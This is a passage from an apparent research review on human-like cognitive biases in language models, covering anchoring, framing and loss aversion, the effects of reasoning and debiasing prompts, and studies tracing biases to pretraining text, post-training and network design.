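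The students may not have been reasoning as badly as this suggests. The questions didn't say how common each cause was or how reliably it worked. Dettki and colleagues describe people's and models' assumptions with this formula:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ

Here n is the number of stated causes present, m is the strength of each cause, and b is the chance of the effect when neither cause is present. Suppose the sprinkler is on half the time. If b is 0 and m is 1, the probability that the sprinkler was on is 100% when the lawn is wet without rain and 50% when it is wet with rain, a fall of 50 percentage points. If b is 0.4 and m is 0.5, the two probabilities are 64% and 55%, a fall of 9 points. The students' answers fell by about 10 points.

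People may therefore be allowing for causes the question leaves out, such as dew. Most models relied more on the stated causes. This works well in a puzzle that lists every cause, but it could mislead a doctor whose patient has an illness nobody has mentioned.

### Does more thinking reduce bias?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgment that slower deliberation can correct, so one might expect these models to be less biased.

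Kraishan tested whether reasoning reduces bias, using 30 of Malberg and colleagues' tests, five for each of six biases. Kraishan ran them on seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, in 12,350 calls. In each family, Kraishan compared answers given after reasoning with answers from the same model with reasoning switched off, or from a similar model without it. Reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any family. The average size of the bias score, ignoring direction, was 0.03 higher with reasoning, with an uncertainty range of −0.01 to 0.07.

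Kraishan could set a limit on the models' thinking but had little control over how much they did. With the highest limit, 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 620 on average. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often went over the limit when it was 1,024, but averaged only about 1,600 and 1,400 at the highest setting. The results therefore don't show how a model would behave if it worked on a decision for an hour.

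The direction of the biases was more surprising. The table compares the average scores with those of the older models that Malberg and colleagues tested. The two studies use different scales, so only the signs of the scores are directly comparable.

| Bias | Malberg and colleagues | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Framing effect | 0.41 | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | 0.33 | −0.59 |
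| Confirmation bias | 0.15 | −0.14 |
| Availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting because of past investment) | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In Kraishan's results, anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were reversed in all seven models. Kraishan suggests that heavy training on human preferences may have overcorrected newer models, leaving them with the opposite biases instead of none.

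Most of these reversals are uncertain because each bias was tested with only five questions. For loss aversion, the uncertainty range runs from −0.91 to 0.03, which includes zero. The agreement between the seven models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions and one oddly worded question could affect all of them. After correction for the number of tests, only the results for anchoring and framing are statistically reliable.

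The reversals could also come from the scoring. Both studies multiply the difference between two answers by k, which marks the direction of the human bias. In most tests, Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, whereas Kraishan does the opposite. Kraishan reports applying the benchmark's k as specified and doesn't mention reversing it. If k was not reversed, human-like shifts in those tests would come out negative. Such a mistake would not affect every bias in the same way, because some of the benchmark's tests instead measure distance from a reference value. Kraishan has released the scored data, so other researchers can check. The finding about reasoning would not be affected, because it doesn't depend on the signs.

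### Problems with something to calculate

Reasoning makes a much bigger difference when models choose between gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compares the choices of 20 models and 360 people with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected payoff. Among the study's leading models, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the rule at 0.86 to 1, while the correlations for models designed for conversation were below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the rule.

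The conversational models often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the gambles or described them as losses instead of gains, while the reasoning models rarely did. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. This study is also narrow, since all its questions are variations on three pairs of gambles.

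GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were tested in both Kraishan's experiment and this one, so the choice of models can't fully explain the contrast. A gamble with a 70% chance of $100 has an expected payoff of $70, and a model that calculates this can ignore how the question describes the gamble. A manager has no similar calculation for deciding what share of a budget to spend on social media. More reasoning can produce arguments for 80% as easily as for 50%, and the irrelevant 87% is still in the prompt. Consistent with this explanation, all the leading models followed the rule less closely when they were given a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, though the change was smaller for the reasoning models.

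*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning made models' preferences more consistent. A consistent model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A small Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on chose between gambles almost entirely by expected value and showed little loss aversion. But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance, as many people do. It reversed the endowment effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it.

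The same model was easy to make irrational. When the prompt told it to feel mild fear, it never gambled, however good the odds. Tak and colleagues suggest that reasoning can make a model more sensitive to such prompts, because the model works out how a frightened person would act and then behaves the same way.

A better result doesn't always mean less bias. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a classic game in which players see three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and have to discover the hidden rule they follow. In each round, the player states a guess and proposes three more numbers, and the experimenter says whether they fit the rule. If the rule is "any increasing numbers", a player who guesses "even numbers going up by two" learns little by proposing 8, 10 and 12. They would learn more from 1, 2 and 3, which don't fit their guess.

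Reasoning raised the average success rate of three Qwen3 models from 21% to 32%. But in all three, it lowered the ratio of tests that did not fit the model's guess to tests that did, from 0.50 to 0.14 in the largest. Testing examples that fit a guess can be useful, because they can refute it if the true rule is narrower, but the rules in this game were generally broad. Across all the models tested, those that more often tested examples that did not fit their guesses found the rule more often.

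### Telling a model to avoid a bias

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts meant to counter four kinds of bias in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. A positive number in the table means an improvement. Each kind of bias has its own measure, so the numbers aren't directly comparable across kinds.

| Kind of bias | Example | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Choosing whichever answer comes first | +40.5% |
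| Social | Filling gaps in a story with stereotypes | +5.9% |
| Information processing | Preferring a product because of its place in a list | −1.1% |
| Judgment | Anchoring, or continuing a project because of past spending | −4.4% |

The figures compare a prompt that neutralises the bias with one that encourages it, so they may overstate how much a user would gain by adding a warning to an ordinary question. The pattern is still informative. A warning that the order of the answers is irrelevant identifies exactly what to ignore, but a warning that an estimate may be too close to an anchor doesn't specify what the estimate should be, so the model may overcorrect or become less accurate in some other way.

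Overcorrection also occurred in the moral dilemmas. When Lee and colleagues asked models to consider moral principles before answering yes or no, omission bias fell and consistency rose. But some of the reduction came with a shift towards acting in both versions of a dilemma. Measuring only omission bias would have made this result look like a success.

Giving a model a procedure to follow can work better than giving it a warning. Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two such procedures from research on people. In the first, the model takes a property of its last example and proposes numbers with the opposite property. In the second, it looks for two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. With these instructions, the average success rate of the six reasoning models rose from 42% to 56%.

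For the five models without reasoning, looking for opposites raised the average success rate from 19% to 25%, but looking for two rules lowered it to 13%. The second procedure may have been too complicated for them to follow without working through it in writing. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on examples of the improved behaviour. Without the instruction, these models did better on a different discovery task and were better at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics.

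Developers with access to a model's activations can also weaken biases by adding a direction to the activations, the same technique that CoBRA, the set of tools for simulated people, uses to strengthen a bias. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. The effect on Llama's other abilities was negligible, but countering judgment biases lowered Qwen's scores on other tests by up to 19 percentage points.

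### Has the model seen the test before?

Famous psychology problems appear in textbooks and on websites, often with both the right answer and the answer people usually give. A model may therefore answer correctly because it remembers the solution, or give the typical human answer because it remembers the experiment. Either way, its answer shows little about how it would decide on a problem it hasn't seen. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that any fixed public test can become a target for training, so a high score partly measures familiarity with the test. They recommend changing the questions from one test to the next.

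Some researchers already try to prevent models from recognizing test questions from their training data. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* uses gambles that resemble the classic ones without repeating them. Dettki and colleagues replaced familiar terms with random strings of letters and numbers in some of their causal questions. Malberg and colleagues asked developers not to train on their 30,000 published tests, but some later models may still have been trained on them.

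### Did GPT-4o change its mind about Putin?

Even a clear result from a new test can be hard to interpret. When people argue for a position they don't hold, they often move towards it afterwards, especially if they believe they chose to make the argument. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own beliefs. People who were ordered to make the argument can blame the order, so they have less need to change their minds.

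Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for this pattern in GPT-4o. They had it write either a positive essay about Vladimir Putin, a negative one, or one about an unrelated subject. They then asked it to ignore the essay and rate Putin on four seven-point scales. In half of the 900 conversations, they told the model which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

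| Essay | Ordered | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The difference between the positive and negative groups was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one. Better essays don't seem to explain the larger difference, since the effect of choice hardly changed when Lehr and colleagues accounted for essay quality, as rated by another model, Claude 3.5. They conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human self, but don't suggest that it is conscious. In an interview in Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, they said that essays about the leaders of China and Egypt gave similar results.

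In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than dissonance. A language model's next words depend on all the text in the conversation, so praise for Putin makes further praise more likely. They showed that an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings whether or not GPT-4o had written it. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

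The simpler explanation probably accounts for most of the shift, since most of it also occurred when the model had no choice, whereas in people an order usually produces little or no change. The extra effect of choice is harder to explain this way, because the essays were of similar quality. But one set of instructions was a demand and the other was a polite request that explained what would help, and models can react strongly to small differences in wording. The model may also have learned from human text that people who choose a position go on to defend it.

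None of these explanations requires a self, and the experiment can't show which one is right. In Dolan (2025), *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, Lehr acknowledges that the mechanism is unknown and that other models might behave differently. The shift was large in every version of the experiment, and it matters more than the mechanism to someone who asks a chatbot for a balanced opinion after having it draft a one-sided speech.

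### Predicting people and advising them

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, so reproducing a human bias can be a success by the model's own objective. Suppose 70% of the people described in the training text make a certain mistake, and the model gives the mistake a probability of q. Its average prediction error, measured by log loss, is

−0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

Suppose people make a particular mistake 70% of the time in the training text, and a language model gives that mistake a probability of q. The model's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy in nats, is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. If q were 0.1, which would fit more rational people, the error would be 1.64. Training therefore pushes the model towards the human rate of mistakes.

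Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should remove human biases from language models. They argue that human shortcuts often work well, and that a model without them isn't neutral because someone has to decide what the corrected answer should be. In their example, a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could swerve and hit one instead. A car with omission bias would continue straight. Removing the bias means deciding that the car should swerve, which is a moral choice rather than a technical correction.

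This is a good objection to treating a low bias score as proof of good judgment, and it applies most clearly to moral questions. It is much weaker when a model gives different answers to the same question. Lee and colleagues' measure of omission bias, for instance, tests only whether a model favours the same outcome when someone rewords the question, not whether the deer should live or die. A developer also doesn't need a moral theory to say that an arbitrary percentage shouldn't affect a budget.

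The argument from prediction also applies mainly to the base model, since later training rewards other things, such as correct answers and answers people like. Even a model that predicts people perfectly doesn't have to imitate them when it gives advice. A good financial adviser knows that many clients will panic and sell when the market falls, and uses that knowledge to help them avoid doing so. A chatbot could predict that most managers would move towards 87% and still recommend a budget that ignores the number.

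## Where in training the acquired biases come from

A chatbot that moves its budget towards an irrelevant 87% may have learned the habit from human text. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), lists this as one of three causes of such biases, along with the design of the network and post-training on ratings from people who are themselves biased.

### What would show that a bias came from text

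If a base model already has a bias, post-training can't have caused it, but the network's design might have. The case that human text caused the bias is stronger if the bias grows as the model trains on more text, is largest where the text is most one-sided, and changes when developers change the text.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked social stereotypes over the course of training. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, to see which of two sentences each considered more probable. One sentence was, for example, "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", and the other was the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards, even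 in post-training.

The researchers also measured how often words occur together in samples of the training text, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Suppose "Italy" and "lazy" each appear in one passage in a thousand. By chance, they would appear together in one passage in a million, and the PMI would be 0. If they appear together in four passages in a million, the PMI is log 4, or 1.39. The models tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly in pairs where the text also favoured it more. This correlation was absent before training and consistently present from step 2,000 onwards.

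Changing the training text had less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models with the same design but trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit moved the models' gender preferences closer to neutral on both tests, but moved their racial preferences in opposite directions on the two.

Anchoring is harder to trace this way because it links a number in a question to a later estimate, rather than one word to another. Researchers studying the origin of cognitive biases have therefore relied on less direct evidence.

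### Swapping the instruction data

The most careful attempt is the 2025 study by Itzhak and colleagues. They started with two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on the Tulu-2 conversations, and T5's developers had tuned it on the Flan language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model separately on each dataset, a method they call cross-tuning. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of the new parameters, for a total of twelve models.

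They then measured 32 biases in each model, 30 of them taken from Malberg and colleagues' tests. The other two were the certainty effect, a preference for a sure outcome over a risky one that is worth more on average, and belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

If the instruction data caused the biases, different base models tuned on the same data should have similar biases. If the base model mattered more, models with the same base should have similar biases whatever their instruction data. The table shows the average scores for four of the biases.

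| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect depended almost entirely on the base model, while loss aversion depended on the instruction data and appeared only in the models tuned on Tulu-2.

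To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. Models with similar biases are close together in this space. The silhouette score measures how well a proposed grouping fits the points. For each model, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The researchers average s over all the models. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that models are no closer to their own group than to the other one.

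Grouping by base model gave a score of 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. In the distances behind these scores, two models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average and two with different bases were 1.33 apart, a difference of 11%. Two models with the same instruction data were 1.24 apart on average and two with different instruction data were 1.28 apart, a difference of less than 4%.

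A silhouette score of 0.104 is weak, since statisticians often treat anything below about 0.25 as little or no structure. The grouping is still unlikely to be a coincidence, because it scored higher than at least 95% of the groupings the researchers made by shuffling the labels. An algorithm that looked for two groups without knowing where the models came from also scored only 0.104. So the base model matters more than the instruction data, but two models with the same base can still have very different biases.

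Some of these differences come from chance in training. When OLMo was finetuned on Tulu-2, its score for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 across three random seeds. The gap between the two explanations, base model and instruction data, also narrowed when Itzhak and colleagues used 6,000 scores, one for each scenario. The silhouette scores were 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the instruction data, both better than chance.

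### Is the base model the same thing as its text?

OLMo and T5 learned from different text, but they also differ in size and network design. Any of these differences could explain why models with the same base had similar biases. Song and colleagues cite the cross-tuning study as evidence that models inherit biases from the errors in human language. The study does not establish this, because Itzhak and colleagues never changed the pretraining text while keeping everything else the same.

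The tuning was also lighter than usual. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. This saved computing time but may have limited how much the instruction data could change the biases. The tuned models still achieved at least 85% of the original versions' improvement on a general knowledge test.

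To check their result without these shortcuts, Itzhak and colleagues tested six fully tuned models that other groups had released, three based on Llama 2 and three on Mistral. Grouping by base model scored 0.096 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.014. This agrees with the main experiment, but there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even if the division by base model fits best, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

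A better test may already be possible with the 25 models that Yahia and colleagues used to study stereotypes. These models have the same design but different training text, so researchers could also test them for anchoring and framing. The main obstacle is that each model has only a billion parameters and no post-training, and such models often fail to give usable answers.

### Copying people described in a prompt

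Another approach is to show a finished model human behaviour and see whether the model copies it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, did this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two had the same value but that people treated them differently. In one condition, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas.

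The models then chose between a lottery and a fixed payment. The lottery paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, so it was always worth 10. When the fixed payment was also 10, 37.5% of the models' responses followed the human preference, taking the fixed payment when it was in the popular currency but not when it was in the other. When the fixed payment was only 5, 17% of responses still followed the human preference, even though this meant giving up half the money.

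In the next experiment, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice doesn't show which currency people like more, since anyone who values them equally would also take the larger amount. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's explanations always treated the choices as evidence that people preferred Tenits.

Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copied behaviour without understanding it. But the prompt said that people "tend to treat them differently" and gave the choices as examples. A human reader might also assume that the examples were meant to show a preference, even though they don't logically imply one.

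The remaining experiments were about loss aversion. The researchers describe its strength with λ, which is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain. They estimated λ from coin tosses in which a win paid $6 and a loss cost a varying amount. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, so they gave it the midpoint, 1.35.

Before making these choices, the models read about an invented experiment in which people had been loss-averse or gain-seeking. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 when the people were loss-averse and about 0.93 when they were gain-seeking. GPT-4o's averages were about 1.24 and 1.07. The supposed number of participants, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference, although a result from 43 people is much less reliable.

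The models also copied loss aversion from real scientific papers that describe it as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave them the abstracts of three reviews, which put the average human λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the abstract with the highest figure and 1.04 after the one with the lowest. Qwen's λ differed in the same direction but by less, at 1.17 and 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers, its highest and lowest λ values were 1.52 and 1.08.

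Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies. But they had told the models to answer using "only" the information in the abstract, so a model that reads that people weigh losses almost twice as heavily as gains may just be following instructions when it does the same.

Even without this instruction, a prompt would be only indirect evidence about training. A model reads the prompt just before it answers, and post-training has taught it to use what the prompt contains. In pretraining, a paper on loss aversion is a tiny part of the text, which also includes textbooks that recommend maximising expected value. The paper can affect a later answer only if it has changed the model's parameters.

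GPT-4o's behaviour without an abstract suggests that this second effect may be weak. Economists and psychologists have written about loss aversion since the 1970s, so GPT-4o's training text must have included a great deal about it. Yet the model's λ was only 1.09 when the prompt didn't mention the subject. A direct test would add papers about loss aversion to the training text of one of two otherwise identical models, then offer both the same bets.

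### Tuning can make a bias stronger

Two years before the cross-tuning study, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) reported results in *Instructed to Bias* that seemed to show that post-training caused the biases. They compared base models with tuned versions on the certainty effect, belief bias and the decoy effect (another name for the attraction effect).

In one test of the certainty effect, a model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The researchers then multiply both probabilities by four, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 option is worth more on average in both versions, but many people switch to the $3,000 when it becomes certain. The bias score is the increase in the share of choices that go to the $3,000 option.

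Belief bias affects arguments such as "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent things. So some diamonds are transparent things." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the transparent gems might all be rubies. The researchers compared arguments about real things with arguments about made-up ones, such as "zints", which nobody has beliefs about. The score is how much more often a model was right when the conclusion's believability pointed to the correct answer.

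| Bias | GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy that favours the cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy that favours the dearer product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

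Most scores rose with tuning. The clearest exception was Flan-T5 with the more expensive product, which it chose almost every time even without a decoy, so a decoy could hardly increase that rate.

The base models may have scored low on bias partly because their answers depended little on the content of the questions. In the decoy tests, GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever the options were. As the GPT models became more accurate at logic, their belief bias also increased. Tuning may therefore make a model's answers depend more on the question, which is necessary for both human-like mistakes and correct answers.

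One result supports this explanation. When the researchers showed the base version of Mistral a few unrelated examples of the question format, its certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as in the tuned version. The base version evidently already had the tendency, and the examples only helped it follow the format. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so this can't be the whole explanation.

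Tuning does not always push a model towards human errors. In the later study, OLMo's certainty effect went from 0.00 to −0.13 after its developers' tuning, and its belief bias for valid arguments went from 0.04 to −0.32. The two studies are compatible if pretraining largely determines which tendencies a model has and tuning determines how strongly they show. Itzhak and colleagues call the hidden tendency a latent bias, but they infer it from the tuned models' answers and have not found it inside a base model.

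### Post-training makes models less human-like

Even if tuning brings out human biases, it makes a model less human-like overall, according to Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of records from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each record contains everything one participant read and did in a session. In one experiment, people saw strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and decided whether each was a real English word.

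The researchers had models predict each response from everything that came before it, and measured the log loss. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B did best, with an average log loss of 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for people's actual responses.

Binz and colleagues then compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. The post-trained models predicted people less well in almost every comparison. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values, averaged 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning.

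Among Qwen models tuned to follow instructions, the gap also grew from one generation to the next:

| Generation | Gap between base and tuned models (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These gaps are measured against base models, which were getting better at predicting people. A growing gap therefore shows that post-training removes more of what the base model could do, but it doesn't prove that newer assistants are less human-like than older ones.

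One possible reason is that post-trained models are overconfident. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. A base model that assigns A a 70% probability has a log loss of 0.61, while a post-trained model that assigns it 95% has a log loss of 0.93. Both models' top prediction is A, so they would be right equally often. But Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' top predictions were also wrong more often, so overconfidence can't be the only reason.

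*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) separates systematic error from random variation in a related task, in which models estimate what groups of people think. Post-training increased the models' systematic error but made their answers vary much less. With only one answer per question, the post-trained models still had lower total error, so a researcher who can ask only once might be better off using one.

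Telling the models about the participant did not help either. Binz and colleagues put an interview before each record, giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The effect on predictions ranged from d = −0.02 to 0.02. It was just as small in studies of child development, where age is known to affect behaviour. This fits the poor results of character descriptions in simulations, although a description could still improve the average for a group without improving the prediction for any one person.

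The problem comes from what developers train models to do after pretraining, not from further training itself. Centaur also had further training, on people's choices in psychology experiments. In experiments left out of that training, it predicted people's choices better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28.

### When the tuned model predicts people better

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found an important exception, in which base models predicted people's decisions better than their post-trained versions did in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. The base models kept their advantage when both versions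 received the same plain text, so the format of the prompt doesn't explain it.

The tuned models won about four times as often as the base models in one-round games, and about twice as often in choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches a model how people ought to behave, which is a good guide to simple decisions but a poor one once players have begun to bluff, retaliate or return favours.

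The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where base models did better in every area, but differences between the two tests could explain this. The records in Psych-201 include a participant's earlier responses, so a model can learn that person's habits, while the lotteries included no history. Shapira and colleagues also measured correlation with the share of people who chose each option. Unlike log loss, correlation doesn't penalise overconfidence as long as the model ranks the problems correctly.

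### More biased and less human-like at once

An invented example helps reconcile the findings on bias and human-likeness. Suppose 40% of people choose an option when a question is worded neutrally, and 60% choose it when the wording favours it. A base model chooses at random in both cases, while a tuned model reacts strongly to the wording.

| | Neutral wording | Favourable wording | Bias score | Average log loss |
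|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Base model | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Tuned model | 10% | 95% | 0.85 | 1.11 |

The log loss for people is the lowest that any model could achieve. The tuned model makes the human mistake and the base model doesn't, but the base model is much closer to what people do because the tuned model exaggerates the mistake. Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas may be a real example of this exaggeration, since the assistants there had a stronger omission bias than people.

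A model can also become less human-like by making fewer mistakes than people, as reasoning models do with gambles. So developers can't infer from a fall in human-likeness whether biases have grown or shrunk, and social scientists can't use a bias score to judge whether a model is a good substitute for a volunteer.

### Order effects from the network's design

Some human-like errors don't require human errors in the training data. Many models favour an answer because of its place in a list, as people sometimes do. In language models, part of the reason may be causal masking, a rule that makes the model process each word using only that word and the ones before it. Most current language models have this rule because they are trained to predict the next word, which must be hidden until they have predicted it.

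When each word can draw only on itself and earlier words, the first word is available to every later word, while the last is available only to itself. Suppose a network reads three words, and each word gives equal weight to all the words it can draw on. After one layer, the third word's representation draws equally on all three words. In the next layer, it draws on the three words' updated representations, which all contain the first word, so the first word's share rises to 61% and the third word's own share falls to 11%. After three layers, the first word's share is 79%.

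Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that in a simplified network this share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the words mean. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) makes the same point by drawing the flow of information as a graph in which every path leads forwards from the first word.

Real networks also contain components that favour nearby words, and Wu and colleagues show that these partly counteract the effect. The combination may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of a long text. But it doesn't determine which answer a model gives, since the base version of GPT-3 chose the last option, not the first. Causal masking might also contribute to anchoring, because the irrelevant 87% comes before the request for a budget, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

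### Answers pulled towards common text

Another source is the task of predicting text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that a model trained on this task will do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even if the question has a single right answer and frequency should be irrelevant. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple cipher. The model succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable series of words.

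It makes sense for a system that is unsure of its decoding to favour the more common sentence, because most messages are ordinary sentences. People also read what they expect to see, and so miss misspelled words. But the model can develop this tendency from text that contains no mistakes, as long as some sentences are more common than others.

The same tendency might explain part of belief bias. "Some diamonds are transparent" is a more probable sentence than "Some diamonds are vegetables", so a model that is more likely to accept probable sentences would appear to judge arguments by their believability. *Embers of Autoregression* predicts that the probability of the question matters too, though less than the probability of the answer.

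### A model that has read only sums

In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) excluded human language from the training data. They trained a network with 10 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on a million calculations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. A rational person would need such calculations to find the expected value of a gamble or the present value of a later payment.

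In one version of the data, all probabilities and amounts were equally common, while in the other their frequencies imitated real life. The probabilities in this second version were distributed like those expressed by English phrases for how likely something is, which are especially often near 0 or 1. The amounts were distributed like payments from British bank accounts, most of which are small.

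The trained network only completes sums and doesn't choose between options. Zhu and colleagues therefore gave it the calculation for each option, recorded its activations, and fitted a statistical formula that used them to predict the share of people who would choose that option. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained in two large datasets.

| Basis of the prediction | Gambles | Payments now or later |
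|---|---|---|
| Expected or present value | 31.6% | 26.1% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | |
| Hyperbolic discounting | | 36.1% |
| Same network, untrained | 21.0% | 21.1% |
| Network trained on evenly spread numbers | 69.3% | 96.1% |
| Network trained on realistic numbers | 70.8% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, from its activations | 66.2% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, from its own choices | 14.2% | 3.0% |
| Network trained directly on human choices | 82.7% | 94.0% |

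The network trained on realistic numbers also represented quantities with distortions like those in humans. Its activations differed less between mid-range probabilities than between those near 0 and 1, and changed faster for losses than for gains. The curve that best fitted its values had a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.4, compared with a classic human estimate of 2.25. The version trained on evenly spread numbers predicted choices almost as well but showed less of this distortion.

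Zhu and colleagues conclude that biases in language models may come from the task, the network's design and the way it handles numbers, with no contribution from language. Their result shows that human text isn't necessary for human-like representations of risk, but not that these representations cause the biases of ordinary chatbots. Llama 3's activations also predicted people's choices well, yet its own choices were nothing like people's.

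The comparison with prospect theory is also uneven, because prospect theory has only a handful of adjustable numbers, while the formula fitted to the network's activations can use up to 960. The researchers chose all of these to match human choices. They corrected the percentages for this, but part of the fit still comes from the human data. Learning arithmetic clearly contributed to the fit too, since the untrained network had just as many adjustable numbers and explained far less.

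This network's bias comes mainly from the task, because nobody built the bias in and the network never saw a human decision during training. But the network's most human-like version depended indirectly on human habits, through the words people use for chance and the amounts they spend.

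## Human ratings, and the difficulty of telling a bias from a value

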